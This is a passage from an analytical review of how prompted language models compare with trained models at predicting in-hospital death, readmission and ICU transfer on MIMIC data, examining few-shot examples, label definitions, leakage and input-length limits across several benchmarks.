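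Accuracy alone would lead to the opposite conclusion, because similar examples raised it from 75.1% to 82.8% by making the model predict death about half as often. Given the note alone, the model predicted death for 36% of patients when only 16% died, so almost any change that reduced these predictions would have raised accuracy. A threshold fitted on separate labelled patients raised accuracy more, to 86.5%, without any examples. Predicting survival for everyone would have scored 83.6%, and similar examples beat this baseline in only 3 of the 11 cancers.

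By an estimate from the study's balanced accuracies, the model flagged about three quarters of the patients who died when it used the note alone, about half with similar examples, and about a third with the fitted threshold. Accuracy rose at each step even though the model missed more deaths. Zhan and colleagues advise against using the fitted threshold in a clinic.

The Brier score is also misleading. Examples improved it from 0.227 to 0.144, but giving every patient the death rate for their type of cancer would do better, at about 0.13, without ranking patients within a cancer type. Patients' predicted scores also cluster near 1. The fitted thresholds were 0.998 or higher, so rounding scores to two decimals would have tied every flagged patient at 1.00.

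Recalibration could correct much of this, but it requires labelled patient records, and a team that has them can train a classifier instead. Logistic regression trained on embeddings of 264 to 1,733 records per cancer had a mean AUROC of 0.855 and a Brier score of 0.118.

### Why the examples did harm

The share of deaths among a patient's five retrieved neighbours predicted that patient's outcome with an AUROC of 0.72, but the model could already reach 0.86 from the patient's own note. To see how the model combined the two, Zhan and colleagues fitted a regression to its answers. If the examples had no effect, the model's prediction from the note alone would have had a weight of 1 and the number of deaths shown a weight of 0. With similar examples, the weights were 0.55 and 0.43, so the model had partly replaced its prediction from the note with the less accurate death count.

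Randomly chosen examples give the clearest evidence that the examples in a prompt affect the predicted risk. The number of deaths among them is unrelated to the patient, yet it still had a weight of 0.17. A patient whose prompt happened to include three deaths got a higher predicted risk than the same patient would have with none.

Prompt length is another possible explanation. Adding five notes lengthened the prompt from about 2,700 tokens to 16,000, and models use long inputs less reliably. Replacing all the notes with short summaries reduced the loss from similar examples to 0.007, which fits either explanation. Testing a prompt padded with irrelevant text would help distinguish the two, but Zhan and colleagues didn't do this.

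The model's internal vectors may still have contained the information. In the development data, the model's answers after five similar examples had an AUROC of 0.795, while a classifier trained on its internal vectors for the same prompts reached 0.845. Some of the classifier's performance may come from the neighbours' outcomes, which the vectors also contain, but the result again shows how much measured performance depends on the way researchers extract the score.

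The finding that examples hurt performance is better supported than the finding that similar examples are no better than random ones. With a stronger retrieval model, similar examples scored 0.021 higher than random ones, but still 0.019 lower than the note alone.

### Comparing prompts on the two main tasks

The change of wording may be the most important result for other studies. With no examples in the prompt, it raised the mean AUROC from 0.828 to 0.858 and accuracy by 28 points. The AUROC gain is larger than the best LSTM's lead over logistic regression on the 48-hour benchmark. It varied between cancers, and for non-Hodgkin lymphoma the original wording ranked patients better. A paper that compares a carefully written new prompt with a hastily written zero-shot one could report a gain of this size for any method.

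Accuracy can also mislead for in-hospital mortality and readmission, because most patients survive and are not readmitted. Predicting survival for everyone would be 86.8% accurate on the 48-hour benchmark, and predicting no readmissions would be 93.5% accurate in ClinicalBERT's full cohort. If a new prompt raises accuracy on either task, readers need the AUROC and the share of patients flagged to tell whether the model predicts better or just flags fewer patients. Reporting these, matching the wording and adding a random-example control require no extra patients, but fitting a threshold does. Van Calster and colleagues would add a calibration plot, the net benefit and a plot of the forecasts for each outcome.

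Examples are less certain to worsen the ranking on the two main tasks. A discharge summary often comes close to stating a cancer patient's prognosis, and may even record a discharge to hospice, so other patients could add little information. Removing hospice patients lowered the scores but left the conclusions unchanged. Notes contain much less information about who will be readmitted. Similar patients might help if their outcomes were about as informative as the patient's own note, and Zhan and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the better results in the glioma study. The notes available at hour 48 are also less complete than a discharge summary, so similar patients could be relatively more informative for a forecast made then.

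The other limitation is the size of the models tested. Similar examples lowered AUROC by 0.034 with the 8B model and by 0.022 with Qwen3-32B, while random examples lowered it by 0.043 and 0.013. With similar examples, Qwen3-32B's accuracy still rose from 77.0% to 85.0% as its AUROC fell from 0.871 to 0.848. Both models are small next to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek models in ClinicRealm, and the 8B model ran with its written reasoning switched off. A much larger model might be less affected by unhelpful examples, or benefit from good ones. Zhan and colleagues tried the original wording only on the 8B model, so it is unclear whether larger models are as sensitive to how the question is phrased.

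## Prompted language models against trained models

Two benchmarks on the MIMIC databases seem to contradict each other. ClinicalBench (Chen et al., November 2024) concluded that language models "still cannot beat traditional ML models" at clinical prediction. ClinicRealm (Zhu et al., final version April 2026) found that the best prompted models beat fine-tuned encoders on clinical notes by a wide margin. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models' inputs and in how each team labelled the outcomes.

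A higher score shows that model A predicts better than model B only if these conditions hold:

1. Both models make forecasts for the same patients.
2. The same label decides whether each forecast was right.
3. Both models receive the same information about each patient.
4. Neither model loses part of that information to a shorter input limit.
5. All of the information existed at the prediction time.
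6. The researchers tuned both models with similar care, which for a prompted model means trying several prompts.
7. The test set has enough deaths or readmissions to rule out chance.

A study that doesn't meet the third or fourth condition can still help a hospital choose between two finished products, because the hospital only needs to know which works better. But it can't show that one kind of model makes better use of a record. A study that doesn't meet the fifth condition can't do either.

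### Codes and measurements

Chen and colleagues gave every model the patient's age and sex and the diagnoses, procedures and drugs of the current admission, written out in words for the language models. They kept only the first visit of each adult. Wang, You and colleagues, in *REACT-LLM*, a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, used measurements and drugs from the first 24 hours in the ICU together with 65 common diagnoses and 27 procedures. They compared 15 language models, most of them larger or newer than those in ClinicalBench, with six trained models. These are some of the AUROCs on MIMIC-III:

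| Benchmark | Model | Death in hospital | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBench | XGBoost | 0.960 | 0.692 |
| ClinicalBench | Support vector machine | 0.957 | 0.717 |
| ClinicalBench | Internist-7B, prompted | 0.873 | 0.477 |
| ClinicalBench | Meditron-7B, prompted | 0.773 | 0.449 |
| REACT-LLM | XGBoost | 0.909 | 0.686 |
| REACT-LLM | Logistic regression | 0.908 | 0.733 |
| REACT-LLM | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 0.870 | 0.467 |
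| REACT-LLM | o3-mini, prompted | 0.859 | 0.502 |
| REACT-LLM | DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 0.836 | 0.429 |

Internist-7B had the highest mortality score of the 15 language models in ClinicalBench's main comparison, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest in REACT-LLM. A gap between trained and prompted models remained as the language models improved, but it shrank from 0.087 in ClinicalBench to 0.039 in REACT-LLM.

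ClinicalBench fails the fifth condition because its inputs include the current admission's diagnosis codes. With those codes alone, logistic regression reached 0.976 on MIMIC-IV in the leakage study by Ramadan and colleagues. Both the prompted and the trained models in ClinicalBench had the leaked codes, and both could connect a code such as "cardiac arrest" with death, but only the trained models could also learn the habits of one hospital's coders, such as which minor complaints they record mainly for less sick patients. Some of the 0.087 difference may therefore come from familiarity with coding in Boston. REACT-LLM probably has the same problem, because Wang and colleagues call their 65 codes "admission diagnoses", but the coded diagnoses in MIMIC come from the final list.

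The F1 scores in ClinicalBench make the language models look worse than their AUROCs do. Flagging every patient gives an F1 of 0.209 for mortality, which implies that 11.7% of the test patients died. Meditron-7B had the same F1, so it must have predicted death for everyone or nearly everyone, yet its AUROC was 0.773. On MIMIC-IV, the larger Meditron-70B had an F1 of 0.479, close to XGBoost's 0.482 and above those of the support vector machine (0.463) and a transformer trained on the codes (0.428). The claim that prompted language models cannot beat trained models is therefore slightly too broad, even for this benchmark.

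Chen and colleagues tried prompting the language models with written reasoning, self-correction, role-play and worked examples, but none of these noticeably improved the forecasts of death or readmission. Fine-tuning raised the language models' scores for predicting mortality, but seldom above XGBoost's. The trained models also stayed ahead when they learned from only 5% of the training data. The confidence intervals are less useful than they look because they measure the variation between five runs on the same patients and leave out the uncertainty from testing a limited number of patients.

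In REACT-LLM, the trained models ran with default settings, so tuning them would probably have widened the gap. But the prompts could also have been improved. Wang and colleagues' main comparison used records written as a running narrative. In a separate test they changed only the layout, and Qwen3-235B's average score over seven tasks was up to 0.064 higher with labelled JSON fields than with comma-separated rows. That difference is larger than the 0.039 gap between XGBoost and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 0.039 gap, since the 600 test patients included about 160 deaths, which puts the margin of error on the difference at roughly ±0.02 to ±0.035.

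### GPT-4 in the emergency department

Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) avoided diagnosis codes in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*. Their MIMIC-IV task makes predictions when a patient is assessed on arrival in the emergency department, using only information staff have by then: age, race, means of arrival, vital signs and the number of earlier visits and stays. The outcome is transfer to an ICU within 24 hours, not death or readmission.

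| Model | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.894 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4 with five similar patients | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| GPT-4 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-3.5 with five similar patients | 0.608 | 0.078 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.517 | 0.060 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made predictions for a random 1,500 cases, while the trees seem to have made them for all 393,576, each time after training on the other nine tenths of the data. Using a random sample shouldn't favour either method, but it makes the GPT scores less certain. Brown and colleagues give an interval of 0.592 to 0.612 for GPT-4, which appears to describe the average of 30 resamples. The margin for a single sample of patients would be √30 times as wide, about ±0.055, which is still far too small to explain a gap of 0.29.

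A more plausible explanation is that ICU transfer depends on local practice as well as illness. The trees could learn from about 350,000 earlier cases how sick a patient must be before this hospital uses an ICU bed. GPT-4 could not learn this from its prompt alone, and five examples gave it very little of that information.

GPT-3.5 ranked patients barely better than chance, yet its Brier score was much better than GPT-4's, probably because it gave nearly everyone a low risk. GPT-4 ranked patients somewhat better but must have given many of them risks that were much too high. Calibration curves confirmed that both models' probabilities were unreliable, while the trees' probabilities almost matched the observed frequencies.

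GPT-4 scored better on fairness than the trees in all 12 comparisons, which covered two hospitals, two measures and three pairs of groups (by race, sex and age). One measure is the average gap between two groups in recall and in the rate of false alarms. The other is the gap in how often the model flags each group. A model that flagged a random 30% of patients would score perfectly on both, so a weak model has an advantage. The second measure also penalises accurate forecasts when the groups' true risks differ, as they do between patients under and over 50. Brown and colleagues note that GPT-4 was fairer but performed poorly for everyone.

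### Why prompted models fell below chance on readmission

All 15 language models in ClinicalBench's main comparison had a readmission AUROC below 0.5, as did 13 of the 15 in REACT-LLM. Scores so consistently below chance mean that something reversed the ranking of patients.

The likely cause is the treatment of deaths. In REACT-LLM, all seven labels apply to the same patients, and a patient counts as readmitted only if another admission follows within 30 days. Those who died in hospital are therefore negative cases, and under such a label even a perfect forecast of death scores below 0.5 for readmission. The AUROC splits into two parts, as it did for the composite label, but with the deaths now among the negative cases:

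AUROC = w × (1 − A_death) + (1 − w) × A_return

Here w is the share of negative cases that are deaths. A_death is the probability that the model scores a patient who died above one who was readmitted, and A_return is the probability that it scores a readmitted patient above a survivor who was not readmitted. In REACT-LLM, 27.0% of patients died and 13.6% were readmitted, so w is 0.270/0.864, or 0.31. The median language model had an AUROC of 0.83 for mortality. If A_death were also 0.83 and the model ranked the remaining patients at random, its readmission AUROC would be 0.31 × 0.17 + 0.69 × 0.5, or 0.40.

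The actual median was 0.47, which corresponds to an A_return of about 0.61. Logistic regression could learn from its training labels that dying patients are never readmitted. If it ranked them low as accurately as it identified them in the mortality task, its score of 0.733 would correspond to an A_return of about 0.65. By this rough estimate, the gap among patients who could return is closer to 0.04 than to the 0.26 between the published scores.

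The same calculation gives a worse result for the older models in ClinicalBench if deaths were counted as negative in the readmission task, which Chen and colleagues do not specify. In that case, a typical model that guessed about returns would score 0.46, and the median score was 0.45. These models would then have had no useful information about who comes back, while the support vector machine would have had an A_return of about 0.68. Removing the deaths and rescoring the existing predictions would resolve this for both benchmarks without rerunning any model.

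This may also be why worked examples improved readmission prediction in REACT-LLM, raising the AUROC of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.077 and that of o3-mini by 0.072. Examples of gravely ill patients labelled "not readmitted" would show a model how the label works. No prompt made a language model perform as well as the best of the trained models.

In the published ClinicRealm article, Zhu and colleagues count a death within 30 days after discharge as a readmission. They also kept patients who died in hospital, who make up 17 of the 200 patients in the test set. All 200 are labelled, 53 as readmissions and 147 as non-readmissions, but the article does not report which label those 17 received.

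The scores are consistent with the 17 deaths being counted as readmissions. *Benchmark Results*, the project's results page, lists a readmission AUROC from discharge summaries of 0.873 for DeepSeek-V3 but only 0.582 for DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest score for mortality. Suppose the 17 deaths are positive cases and DeepSeek-R1 gave them the lowest risks on the list because a dead patient cannot be readmitted. If it ranked the other 36 positive cases with an AUROC of 0.86, its overall AUROC would be 36/53 × 0.86, or 0.58. This matches the reported score but does not prove the explanation, since unusable answers, which the team replaced with a risk of 0.5, could also have lowered the score. If the explanation is right, almost a third of ClinicRealm's "readmissions" are patients who died in the hospital, and DeepSeek-R1 scored lower because it correctly gave them a low risk of readmission.

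### Discharge summaries and the 512-token limit

ClinicRealm's most striking result is in predicting in-hospital death from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached an AUROC of 0.979 without training on the task, and GPT-5 reached 0.976. The best fine-tuned encoder, GatorTron, is listed at 0.915 on the results page.

The published article confirms that every encoder and every fine-tuned model received at most 512 tokens, while prompted models received up to 8,192. The 512-token limit applied even to Clinical-Longformer, which can take 4,096. The median discharge summary in the LCD benchmark has 1,687 words, so 512 tokens cover less than a third of it. If the software cut off the end of longer texts, as it normally does, GatorTron would have received the patient's complaint and history, while the prompted models would also have received the hospital course and the patient's condition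 at discharge.

*Mortality prediction for ICU patients with mental disorders using large language models* suggests how much the missing text could matter. It describes fine-tuning Asclepius, a clinical language model, on discharge summaries of three lengths. The model's F1 was 0.74 with 512 or 1,024 tokens and 0.79 with 2,048. It improved only when the model received the later part of the summary, as one would expect if that part comes closest to stating the outcome.

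The other problem is leakage, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. In the published article they call this task retrospective and say that they removed words such as "expired" and "deceased". The effect of this filter is unclear because o3-mini's two scores (97.45 and 87.59 out of 100) are the same in the article and on the older results page. The team may have applied the filter from the start or kept scores from before it. Either way, Röhr and colleagues found that MIMIC-IV notes reveal deaths in more ways than a word list can catch. Gemma 3, with only four billion parameters, scored 0.966, which also suggests that the task requires recognising an outcome more than forecasting one.

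The effect of adding measurements supports the same conclusion. GPT-5 scored 0.976 from the summary alone, 0.813 from structured data alone and 0.920 from both together. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of combining two kinds of data in one prompt. That may be right, but if the summary nearly states how the stay ended, measurements have little to add and can easily distract the model.

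With 17 deaths, the margin of error on the gap between the best prompted model and GatorTron is about ±0.06, roughly the size of the gap. The readmission result is statistically stronger, because there are 53 positive cases and the gap is larger (0.876 for o3-mini, 0.760 for GatorTron). A discharge summary is also a fair input for predicting readmission. But the difference in input length applies here too, and if deaths in hospital count as readmissions, a model that reads to the end of the summary can identify them.

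### The fairest tests on notes

In the published article, Zhu and colleagues added the test on first-day MIMIC-III notes, which avoids the leak. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.898 for GPT-5, 0.884 for DeepSeek-V3.1 with written reasoning and 0.880 for the fine-tuned GatorTron.

Zhu and colleagues call DeepSeek-R1's lead of 0.028 over GatorTron a "significant improvement". The test set again has 200 patients, 20 of whom died. Even if the two models' errors are strongly correlated, the margin of error on the lead is about ±0.06, so GatorTron could well be the better model. GatorTron was also limited to 512 tokens. The team joined the notes chronologically, so GatorTron probably received only the first note or two of the day, while the prompted models received most of them.

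GatorTron's pretraining text included MIMIC-III notes, possibly those of the test patients, so Zhu and colleagues regard its score as an optimistic upper limit for encoders. That is reasonable as far as pretraining goes, but GatorTron also received only a fraction of the input text, which would have lowered its score, and the article doesn't show which effect is larger. The safest reading of this test is that a prompted model with no labelled examples did about as well as an encoder trained on thousands of them.

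*Predicting 30-Day Mortality and Readmission Using Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) removes the leak in another way, by predicting outcomes after discharge. It compares trained models, commercial language models and physicians on MIMIC-IV summaries. The trained models predicted both outcomes better than the language models and the physicians did. For all three groups, death (3% of cases) was easier to predict than readmission (21.1%).

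None of the three reached the study's standard for clinical use, a Matthews correlation coefficient above 0.8. This coefficient is 1 for perfect yes-or-no forecasts and 0 for guessing:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the correct positive and negative forecasts, and FP and FN are the false alarms and the missed cases. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients die and a model flags 30 patients, 24 of them correctly. Its coefficient is 0.79, just below the standard, and its F1 is 0.80. The best F1 in the LCD benchmark, on much the same task, was about 0.32. Failing this standard is therefore weak evidence about whether a forecast could be useful.

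The physicians' result is the most interesting because it suggests that the summaries themselves limit what anyone can predict. It is probably also the least certain, since a physician would have to read about 1,000 summaries to come across 30 deaths. Physicians have also normally met the patient before they make a forecast, so the comparison tests how well they read a summary rather than how well they judge a case.

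### The case for prompting when data are scarce

Zhu and colleagues do not claim that prompted models are best at everything. On structured data, they found that networks trained on the full MIMIC-IV training set of 8,750 patients did better. AdaCare, a network designed for health records, reached 0.943 for death in hospital, and the best result they highlight for a prompted model was 0.860, from GPT-4o. (These scores are not true forecasts either. The models received data up to discharge or death. For stays longer than a week, they received the last seven days in detail and a single summary of everything earlier.)

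Zhu and colleagues argue for prompting language models in hospitals that have hardly any labelled data. When they trained the conventional models on only ten patients, five who died and five who survived, AdaCare fell to 0.800 and the others did worse, while GPT-4o scored 0.860. A hospital facing a new disease has no large training set, and they think it would do better to prompt a language model than to wait for more data.

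This is a real advantage if it holds, but the evidence is limited. GPT-4o scored 0.860 when the prompt included worked examples and 0.762, below AdaCare, when it did not. With 17 deaths in the test set, the margin of error on a difference of 0.06 is about ±0.08. Choosing a different ten training patients might also have changed the scores considerably.

The benchmark also covers a disease that was new at the time, using the records of 485 COVID-19 patients from Tongji Hospital in the first months of the pandemic. Boosted trees trained on ten patients reached an AUROC of 0.994, which left the language models almost no room to improve on them. However, the forecast was unusually easy because the records run to the end of each stay. Ten labelled patients is also an extreme assumption, since most hospitals have hundreds of past ICU stays. In ClinicalBench, the trained models still did better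 than the language models with a twentieth of the training data. Testing at 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 labelled patients would show how many a trained model needs to overtake a prompted one.

Language models can also explain their predictions, so Zhu and colleagues asked for written reasoning. Five clinicians who knew each patient's outcome rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Discharge summaries nearly state that a patient died, which makes those deaths easier to explain. Explanations of deaths predicted from these summaries averaged 4.30 for accuracy and safety and 4.65 for clarity and usefulness, while those for readmission averaged only 2.80 and 3.13.

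In 100 randomly chosen cases from the same review, the best language model for each task gave 15 correct warnings, 60 false alarms and 24 correct all-clears, and missed one case. Accuracy was 39%, whereas flagging nobody would have given 84%. AUROC does not reflect these false alarms because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. The ranking may be excellent, but a hospital would need labelled patients to choose a workable threshold, which weakens the case for a model that needs no labelled data. Prompted models can also flag too few patients. In *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction* (2026), prompted models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet found fewer than 30% of readmissions in data where 4% of cases were positive.

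### How old the tested models are

None of these comparisons includes a model released in 2026. The newest models are GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both released in August 2025, which Zhu and colleagues ran that September. As of December 2026, the leading companies have replaced them several times. In May 2026, ClinicRealm's results page for notes still had no model newer than spring 2025. The other studies used older models. ClinicalBench used open models from 2024 and earlier, and Brown and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from 2022 and 2023. The tEHR study appeared in 2026, but its weak zero-shot result, an AUROC of 0.627 for in-hospital death, comes from Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023.

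These results therefore can't support a claim that language models in general predict worse than trained models, nor do they show that a current language model would do better. Newer models did not reliably score higher within the studies. On first-day notes, GPT-5 scored slightly below the older DeepSeek-R1, and in REACT-LLM, Claude 4 scored 0.825 for mortality, below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.870. GPT-4 did beat GPT-3.5 at predicting ICU transfers, but both were far behind the tree-based models. A stronger model might detect a detail in a nursing note that earlier ones missed, but it still could not learn from a prompt how one hospital uses its ICU beds.

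Some researchers combine the two approaches. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a structured summary of how ill each emergency patient was, then used the summaries in a second stage to predict which patients would return and need admission. Their data come from two other medical centres, so the scores would not be comparable with those on MIMIC.

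### The conditions applied to each study

| Study and input | Higher score | Patients and label | Information and length | Prediction time | Tuning | Outcomes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, codes | trained | same patients; deaths may count as "not readmitted" | same | invalid: codes assigned after discharge | several prompts and fine-tuning tried | 11.7% deaths, 7.3% readmissions |
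| Brown and colleagues, emergency data | trained | 1,500 sampled cases against the full data; ICU transfer | same | valid | default trees; prompts with and without examples | ICU transfers among 1,500 cases |
| Wang and colleagues, codes and first-day data | trained | same patients; deaths count as "not readmitted" | same | probably invalid because of the codes | default trained models; several prompts | about 160 deaths, 80 readmissions |
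| Zhu and colleagues, discharge summaries | prompted | same patients; deaths after discharge, and perhaps in hospital, count as readmissions | 512 tokens against 8,192 | invalid for death, valid for readmission | one learning rate for encoders | 17 deaths, 53 readmissions |
| Zhu and colleagues, first-day notes | prompted, within the margin of error | same | 512 tokens against 8,192 | valid | one learning rate for encoders | 20 deaths |
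| Zhu and colleagues, structured data | trained on the full data; prompted against ten training patients | same patients; readmission label as above | same records | invalid for death, valid for readmission | three learning rates for networks; three prompts | 17 deaths, 53 readmissions |
| *Predicting 30-Day Mortality and Readmission Using Hospital Discharge Summaries* | trained, ahead of language models and physicians | outcomes after discharge | discharge summaries for all | valid | commercial models used off the shelf | 3% deaths, 21.1% readmissions |
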